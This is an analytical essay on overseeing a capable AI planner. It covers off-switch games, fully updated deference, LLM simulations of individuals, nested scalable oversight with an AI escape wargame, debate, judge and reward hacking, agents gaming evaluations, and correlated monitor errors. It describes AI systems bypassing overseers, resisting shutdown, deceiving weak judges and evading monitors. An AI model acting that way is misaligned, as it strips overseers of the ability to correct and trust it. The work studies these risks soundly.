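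An overseer model trained on the minister's past decisions is almost by definition a human simulator, because it predicts what she would believe and approve. It could still be part of a substitute for her if something else supplied the facts. The planner would first have to translate its information about a gas contract into terms she understands, and then predict how she would judge the contract given those facts. If the translation fails, better predictions of her judgement only make the planner better at finding contracts that would fool her.

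### Options that the overseers have no concept of

A translator also needs human concepts to translate into. The diamond is an easy case because everyone knows what it means for a diamond to be missing. A very capable system might have options that fit no human concept well, and nobody can give a direct example of one. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* addresses this by imagining that ants had aligned humans with the ants' interests, and consists largely of short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

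In one memoir, the ants have made humans feel satisfaction from killing anteaters, so the humans farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

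In the memoir that most resembles oversight by predicted approval, a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" decides what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has concluded, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. The Council long ago gave up asking the ants about such things. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead decided to maximise ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

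One reply is that people are much better at learning than ants. Yudkowsky's Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, could learn about it with several years of teaching. If people could understand any option given enough time and help, the planner would at least be predicting a view they could come to hold. Conitzer takes this possibility seriously but sees no good reason to be confident that people can understand everything important. He suggests that many alignment researchers have in mind a smaller gap in understanding.

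I think his argument implies that oversight based on predicted approval would still work reasonably well for a planner somewhat better than a ministry, but much less well for the kind of system he describes.

The ministry could also restrict the planner to actions that people can understand with effort, but it would then give up whatever its equivalent of the antifungal drug would be.

### When it pays a system to ask

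If a prediction of approval may be wrong, the planner could sometimes check it by asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to ask. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

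Suppose the planner is considering an action that is worth +10 to the minister with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. She knows which value is correct, but the planner does not. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it asks, and she never makes a mistake, she approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

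Now suppose the minister gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 when e is greater than 2/11, or about 18%. Above that error rate, a planner that cares only about her interests serves them better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

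If the minister never refuses a good action but sometimes approves a bad one, asking her is never worse for the planner than acting without asking, because it would have taken the bad action anyway. This is true even if she approves everything, although her answers then give the planner no useful information. If she never approves a bad action but refuses good ones more than 2 times in 9, the planner does better to bypass her.

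The planner's reason to ask also shrinks as its overseer model improves:

| Planner's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a faultless overseer | Overseer error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gets a similar result for an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The assistant does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the user's answer will mislead it. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, so a realistic assistant could easily expect a chance that high. Neth adds that some systems may not value new information at all, for example if they give special weight to the worst case and think they could be misled.

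If the planner's probabilities are right, bypassing an unreliable minister is better for her in this model. But an overconfident planner may act when it should ask. Suppose it puts the chance that an action is good at 99% when the true chance is 90%, and the minister errs 5% of the time. It will act without asking and achieve an average value of 7, when asking would have achieved 8.45. Developers can't solve this by making the planner as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty stops a system from choosing useful actions.

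The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a system may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a computer's owner knows whether it runs an old or a new operating system, while her assistant knows whether a piece of code suits the old one or the new one. Each combination is equally likely:

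| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

The owner can't see which code the assistant has, so if it always asks, she does best to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Garber and colleagues also prove that a system never needs to defer if it observes everything its overseer observes. If instead it can tell her everything it observes, it can leave the whole decision to her. A planner that outgrows its overseers is likely to come closer to observing everything they observe, but further from being able to tell them everything it observes.

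### Once the system has learned what people want

Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, is that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only by giving her the chance to switch it off. A planner could also read the minister's speeches, study her past decisions or watch what she does. If she errs 10% of the time, asking her is worth 7.9. If the planner could block the switch, learn from other evidence whether the action is good, and then decide, it would achieve 9.

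Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A system that is uncertain about people's values may defer to them because they know something it doesn't. But once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown so that it can finish learning and act later. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the system will average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the result.

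This would be harmless if the system ended up with the right values, but it becomes a problem if the system's initial range of possibilities excludes them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The system does not know which colour that is and can learn it from people, but nothing they do can teach it that they don't want the paperclips.

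Defenders of the approach reply that the problem is the wrong initial range, which would be a problem for almost any design. If the range includes what people actually want and the system learns well, it will do what they want by the time it stops deferring. Defenders can also argue that full updating may be a long way off, and that researchers could keep improving the range in the meantime. These are fair replies to the claim that uncertainty about values is useless. But they are less help to someone who wants an off switch in case the designers made a mistake, because the designers may have chosen the wrong range.

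Even when the correct possibility is among those considered, behaviour may not be enough to identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes this limit.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a case with two possible goals, in which every action that is best for the person's real goal is also best for the other. Suppose the planner thinks it equally likely that the minister cares only about cost or about both cost and clean air. She buys gas, which is the single best choice if she cares about both, but ties for best with one other option if she cares only about cost. Her choice raises the planner's probability that she cares about clean air from one half to two thirds, and no higher, however rational she is. If gas had been the single best choice under either goal, the planner would have learned nothing.

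*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the designers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a risky action is worth 2 to people half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe alternative is worth 1. The system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the loss of 50 into a gain of 54. A faulty system rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so nothing people tell it will change its choice.

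The disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than people can gain from all the other cases together. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty system assigns a lower expected value to obeying it. If programmers hard-code the system to obey the button, people can order the safe alternative and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. Even this fails if the system can avoid situations in which the button works. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain systems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

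Other researchers have tried to build in deference without deriving it from uncertainty about values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a system that is already trying to serve people's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's hope that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown will produce a system that tends to stay correctable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a correctable system could still do harm.

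### How well language models predict particular people

Whether predicted approval could work also depends on how accurately models predict individuals. Language models learn from writing by people with very different beliefs, so they have material for imitating many kinds of people. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), which gives simulated people a personality questionnaire, notes that these simulations mimic real people to varying degrees and that researchers dispute their use.

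The best-known evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They repeated all three tasks two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person would.

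The early result, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports it, was that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The team has since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several kinds of information about each person:

| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
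| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Simulation from demographics such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations is 92% as accurate as the person's own second attempt, but always guessing the most common answer is 75% as accurate and requires no knowledge of the person. The best simulation gains 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that guess and people's own consistency, or about two thirds. Simulations based on demographics gain about one point, so a ministry that predicted a citizen's approval from his age, race and party would learn almost nothing about him in particular.

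A model can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Someone who gives one of two answers 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time will give the same answer on two attempts 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. If a model's accuracy only matches the person's 82% consistency, part of its error is therefore its own.

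The results were weakest for choices with money at stake. In the economic games, simulations given the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.27 of simulations given only demographics. People's own error when they retook the games was 0.21. The simulated players also chose more like textbook money-maximisers than the real players did. Approving a gas contract is probably more like these games than like answering a question about religion or family, because the minister has to weigh real gains and losses. A simulated minister might accept a profitable contract that the real one would refuse as unfair.

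Simulations of groups based on demographics also make people's opinions look less varied than they are and tie them too closely to political ideology. Park and colleagues found that adding interviews and surveys removed about half of the typical distortion. The remaining half matters more for a proposal like Yudkowsky's, which has to find where a whole population agrees, because a simulated population may agree more than the real one.

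The best model, which the researchers trained further on other participants' answers to the same questions, matched 75.2% of answers. That method works for questions that many people have already answered, but it would help much less with a plan nobody has seen before, which is when the minister most needs a reliable prediction.

Researchers have extended these simulations, sometimes called digital twins, to more practical subjects. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares twins built from demographics with twins built from survey answers on attitudes to retirement. *Conditional Endorsement* uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and cites a simulation of universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents. Studies like these can help a government find objections it had missed, but they can't establish that the public approves of a policy unless somebody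 also asks the public.

### What a substitute would have to do

An overseer model could be highly accurate on ordinary questions and still be a poor overseer, because the planner searches for plans that score well. Suppose the planner considers 10,000 plans, of which the minister would approve 100 after proper thought, and the model predicts her decision correctly 99% of the time for good and bad plans alike. It will predict approval for 99 of the good plans and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones, so she would have refused half of the plans that pass. Tests of the model therefore need to measure its accuracy on the plans it lets through.

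The minister could do this by studying a random sample of those decisions herself. If the predictions matched her considered verdict in all 300 cases sampled, she could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. At four hours per case, the check would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. An error rate of just under 1% would still mean nearly 30 wrong decisions in a plan of 3,000. The planner also must not be able to tell which decisions she would check, since a system that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

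Her verdicts are a good standard only if she has the relevant facts. The sample can reveal a human simulator only if some cases contain problems that her usual evidence would hide but that the auditors know about from another source. The ministry could plant such problems, but only the kinds it can think of.

The planner must also leave her opinions alone. It could make its predictions come true by persuading her to like whatever it was going to do, and the sample would show excellent agreement. Neth mentions a related worry, that an assistant may have a reason to change its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. One safeguard would be to record her judgements on a set of cases before the planner starts advising her, and to investigate any later change that closely follows its advice.

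When a prediction is too uncertain, the system has to stop and ask, as Yudkowsky wanted. This works only if its confidence is accurate, and in the off-switch calculations, overconfidence quickly removes its reason to ask. The minister therefore also needs a way to stop the planner even when it predicts that she would want it to continue. If the shutdown depended on the planner's model of her, one error in that model could both cause the disaster and prevent her from ending it.

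People would also have to choose, perhaps in a written constitution, whose approval the system predicts and how much it may idealise them. They can't leave that choice entirely to predicted approval. If the ministry asked the planner which version of the minister she would want it to consult, the planner would already need a version of her to predict her answer. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that a system needs a satisfactory way of extrapolating people's wishes before it can look for the best one. People would have to judge at least the first method without the system's help.

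## Using AI systems to oversee other AI systems

If people have to judge at least the first step without help, they could try to make that step small. The ministry's auditors can't check the planner, but they could check a much weaker AI system whose work they can still follow. Once they trusted that system, it could check a slightly stronger one, and so on until one was strong enough to check the planner. The minister would then have a judgement from something other than the planner, which she wouldn't get from a planner that predicts her approval.

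Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems, and nested scalable oversight for a chain like this one. AI companies have a practical reason to like the idea, because they already have an older model to check each new one with. Proponents hope that every gap in the chain will be small enough to manage, even though the gap between the auditors and the planner is too large.

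### Guards and Houdinis

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to put numbers on this hope. It treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to stop misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Each language model has one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

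p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These scores measure skill at a particular game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They modelled the link between the two as a line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of general capability g₁, a model is too weak to play, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its skill rises steadily. Above g₂ it already plays as well as anything can. If E₁ is the lowest skill and α is the slope, a model with general capability g has skill

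- E₁ when g is at most g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁) when g is at least g₂.

The upper limit could help overseers. A superintelligent system can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because careful play always earns at least a draw. Similarly, if people found a form of oversight in which Houdinis reached their limit early, further capability would not help them escape. The slopes also matter, because if 100 points of general capability add 100 points to a Houdini's skill but only 50 to a Guard's, Guards will fall behind even if both gain general capability equally.

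### Four games and a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to the results of up to fourteen language models in four games. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard is the judge. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hides a flaw in a working program, and a Guard inspects it. In Wargames, a Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and a Guard tries to stop it. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides who won.

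They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the starting Guard in general capability, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
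| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas a Guard that played at random would almost never win the other games. The Wargames figure happens to be close to the 9% from the Elo formula, but it measures something different, since a 400-point gap in general capability can produce a much larger or smaller gap in skill at a given game.

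None of these rates would be acceptable in a dangerous industry. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. Success also falls as the gap widens, and according to their post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, it quickly approaches zero beyond about 1,000 points. But the models they tested spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so even the 400-point estimates assume that the lines stay straight well beyond the data.

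### When another step helps

In this model every step has to work, because a bad system that wrongly passes its check becomes the overseer of the next one. If each of five independent steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To reach 90% overall, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

Adding steps makes each gap smaller but also adds another chance to fail. Suppose the planner is 800 points more capable than the strongest system that the auditors can check themselves. Skill rises point for point with general capability on both sides, and a Guard has an advantage of *a* points over a Houdini of the same general capability. If the chain has n equal steps, the formula from Engels and colleagues gives

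P(n) = [1 + 10^((800/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 23% | 85% |

If overseers have no advantage, each extra step makes oversight less likely to succeed. Even if the steps were tiny, a Guard would beat an equally capable Houdini only half the time, and a chain of ten steps would seldom succeed because the Guard must win at every step. With a 400-point advantage, a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini ten times in eleven, and four steps work much better than one, though the four-step chain still fails two times in three. So nested oversight can extend an advantage that overseers already have, but can't create one. Looking for tasks in which checking is easier than cheating would help the ministry more than adding overseers.

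It would also need a new chain whenever it bought a better planner. If each chain had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them had worked would drop below half by the fourteenth planner.

Treating every failure as final is probably too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. If a weak overseer approves a flawed successor, the auditors might notice the bad results and go back a step. The assumption that failures are final is more realistic for a flawed system that behaves well until it has been promoted.

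### What the games leave out

The first overseer in a real chain is a person, but no people took part in these games. A human auditor differs from a language model in more than strength, and nobody knows how a person would score on either scale. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena scores are an imperfect measure of intelligence. They also note that their Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

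The Guard is also always on duty in the games, whereas companies have to make sure that their own monitoring is running. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the system that OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its AI agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR, which published the findings, has not evaluated that claim.

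### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is an attempt to give overseers the kind of advantage that a chain of overseers needs. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to be as capable as either debater, because each debater has an equally capable opponent looking for its mistakes.

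A debater who defends a false answer has to make every part of the argument look sound, because the opponent can win by exposing one bad part. Suppose the planner says that none of its 3,000 decisions is ruinous, and a rival system shows an auditor a ruinous contract. If the planner defends the contract with a long argument, the rival picks the step it thinks is false, the planner defends that step, and they continue until they disagree about something the auditor can look up, such as a delivery date. If each argument has ten parts, four rounds can narrow 10,000 small claims to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate to decide a complex question correctly.

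Debate works only if the rival AI detects the flaw in its opponent's argument and tries to expose it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

### What judges made of debates

Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results. When Khan and colleagues let debaters quote from a passage the judge could not see, debate made weaker judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found much smaller benefits, or none, on tasks where the judge could see all the information, such as mathematics and coding problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from fetching evidence rather than from helping the judge check an argument.

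The usual comparison in these experiments is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. In many experiments, researchers assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would if the model could argue for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues let the model choose its answer, then added a critic that could agree or disagree. They used coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full.

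The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections, but not when the judge merely summarised them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so one independent criticism supplied most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, because a critic that is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers can add little.

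People may respond to debates differently from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken view of the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy. Weighted voting by groups of judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

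These are real improvements, but 57.6% is not much better than chance when there are two possible answers. AI judges were far more accurate to begin with, and debate helped them less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A ministry therefore couldn't learn how well debate would work for its auditors by testing it on language models.

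Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. This moved verdicts towards the manipulating side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulation without this selection might have a smaller effect. But training debaters to win would similarly select for tricks that work.

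*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still disclose information through the transcript that it should withhold, which may cause harm.

### Training against a judge

Developers would like to use debate to train models as well as to check finished answers, but training demands more of the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. They knew the correct answers but didn't use them in this training.

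When the model argued alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because when nobody knows the right answers, nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy collapses.

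In early runs, the critic beat the solver on almost every question by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but some sound objections need more. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, although a round of rebuttal partly made up for this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also don't know whether the benefits extend to questions without a checkable answer, where overseers most need them.

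A judge can be vulnerable to a model that is no stronger than it is. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports experiments with small models in which most judges were at least as large as the models they judged. One judge was six times the size of its model. During training, the share of the model's answers that this judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A still larger judge accepted a solution that was right until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

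Judges that were better at recognising wrong answers at the start generally remained more reliable. Wang's twelve pairings all used school-level arithmetic problems, and they couldn't cleanly separate this effect from that of the capability gap. Still, the results suggest that a ministry shouldn't trust an overseer just because it scores higher than the system it oversees.

### Flaws that neither side can find

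Debate has a deeper problem when both sides know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten groups and makes a separate claim for each group that it contains no actual factor. At least one claim is false, but the honest opponent can only guess which. If it challenges a true claim, it loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

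*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. Its reward is larger the more wrong the estimate turns out to be.

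Suppose exactly one of the ten claims in the example is false, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover can't locate the factor either, it can only pick a claim at random and say that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power.

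The drawback is that honest provers have to make stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support it would survive if a sixth of all the studies were flawed, and its ρ is 4. But the claim that none of a plan's 3,000 decisions is ruinous fails if even one is, so its ρ is 3,000. Even if each decision had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being ruinous, there could be a 30% chance that the plan contained a ruinous one.

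The protocol saves a lot of work for stable arguments, but little or none for a claim that depends equally on every part. It will reject some true arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Rejecting them is safer than accepting false ones, but it makes the protocol less useful for showing that nothing in a plan is disastrous. The planner would have to find a more stable argument, perhaps by adding reserves to the plan so that no single contract could ruin the country.

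### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate uses a second strong system to help a weak judge. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a weak supervisor might be enough without that help. They trained a GPT-4-level model on answers from a GPT-2-level model, including its mistakes. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own full ability, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

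One explanation for why a strong student model can outperform its weaker teacher is that the student already has the relevant ability, and the teacher's answers mostly show it which task to do. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes other explanations, including that training may stop before the student has learned the teacher's errors. Stopping early works best if the errors are hard to learn. If the teacher always makes the same mistake, the student may learn that too, as would a human simulator, a model that predicts what a human would answer.

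Later researchers have improved the methods considerably, at least on small models. They measure the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the student is no better than its teacher and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on the problem and reached 0.23. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days and about $18,000 of computing. The agents gamed their evaluations in ways Anthropic did not anticipate, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

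*Trust Functions* (2026) instead has the student learn when to trust its teacher. It notes that wrong labels given with high confidence can do great damage when the student faces cases unlike those it trained on. That would be the minister's situation in an unprecedented winter. A student may also do what its teacher wants only where the teacher can see. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier research that called this problem weak-to-strong deception.

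Researchers need the correct answers to calculate the gap recovered. They can use this measure to compare methods on questions that people have already settled, but the ministry would have to assume that the method still worked for the planner's hardest decisions.

### Overseers with the same blind spots

A natural way to strengthen a weak step is to give it two overseers and let either one stop the system. If each misses 10% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. A chain of five such steps would work 95% of the time, compared with 59% for one overseer per step. But if their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r:

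| Correlation between errors | Chance that both miss | Chance that all five steps work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 59% |

The errors of real models are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is large, though it might be smaller on other questions, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

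If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation would not raise that above 1.3. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

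Similar training probably explains much of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels of AI judges and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same model. Panels that mixed model families did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent, so buying from different companies helps less than one might hope.

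Greater capability may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them may still be more accurate, but the mistakes that remain are harder for another model to catch. In a chain of overseers, the strongest systems would check one another at the top, where people are least able to help.

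Reading models' internal activity doesn't seem to make their errors independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied 15 open-weight models. When researchers used internal activity in place of the models' stated answers, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The errors were still at least as correlated as before (0.28 compared with 0.25), so the improvement came from greater accuracy.

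All these calculations treat failures as accidents. A planner that could predict its overseers might find decisions that they would all misjudge, and adding another overseer with the same blind spot would hardly help. The ministry would gain more from a check that works differently, such as a proof that a small program can verify, an engineer who inspects the pipeline, or a gas meter in someone's house. A meter's readings don't depend on the planner's training data, but they show a shortage only after it has begun.

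## Keeping the system narrow or limiting how far it exceeds people

Meters, auditors and rival AI systems are all ways to catch the mistakes of a planner that is better at planning than the people responsible for it. The ministry could avoid much of this work by buying a planner that lacks an ability needed to escape control, or by supporting rules that stop developers from building systems too far ahead of people. Either way, it would be trying to make the tool assumption true instead of taking it for granted.

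### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for the first approach in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). In his terms, an agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it, while a tool does the same calculation but only shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't drive the car.

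Karnofsky's tool can be as intelligent as its developers can make it. It lacks only the ability to carry out its plans. The ministry therefore loses speed, because nothing happens until a person acts. The protection depends on how well that person can judge the plan. A driver, for example, can see that a route crosses a closed bridge. The minister's planner was already a tool in this sense when it only advised her, but she still signed nearly everything because she had no grounds to refuse. If an official carries out each recommendation without reading it, he and the planner together behave much as an agent would.

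Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is that a tool has to wait for a person, so a company that lets its system act will outcompete one that doesn't. The second is that agents are better at thinking, because thinking involves choosing which data to look at, which calculation to run next and when to stop.

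The search for a gas leak shows how much the choice of measurements can matter. Suppose a pipeline has 1,024 sections, and a pressure reading at any point shows which side of it the leak is on. A system that chooses where to take each reading can halve the remaining stretch each time and find the leaking section in ten readings. After ten readings at random points, the leak could still be in any of about 170 sections on average. A tool could also recommend where to take each reading, but the search would pause ten times while an engineer took one.

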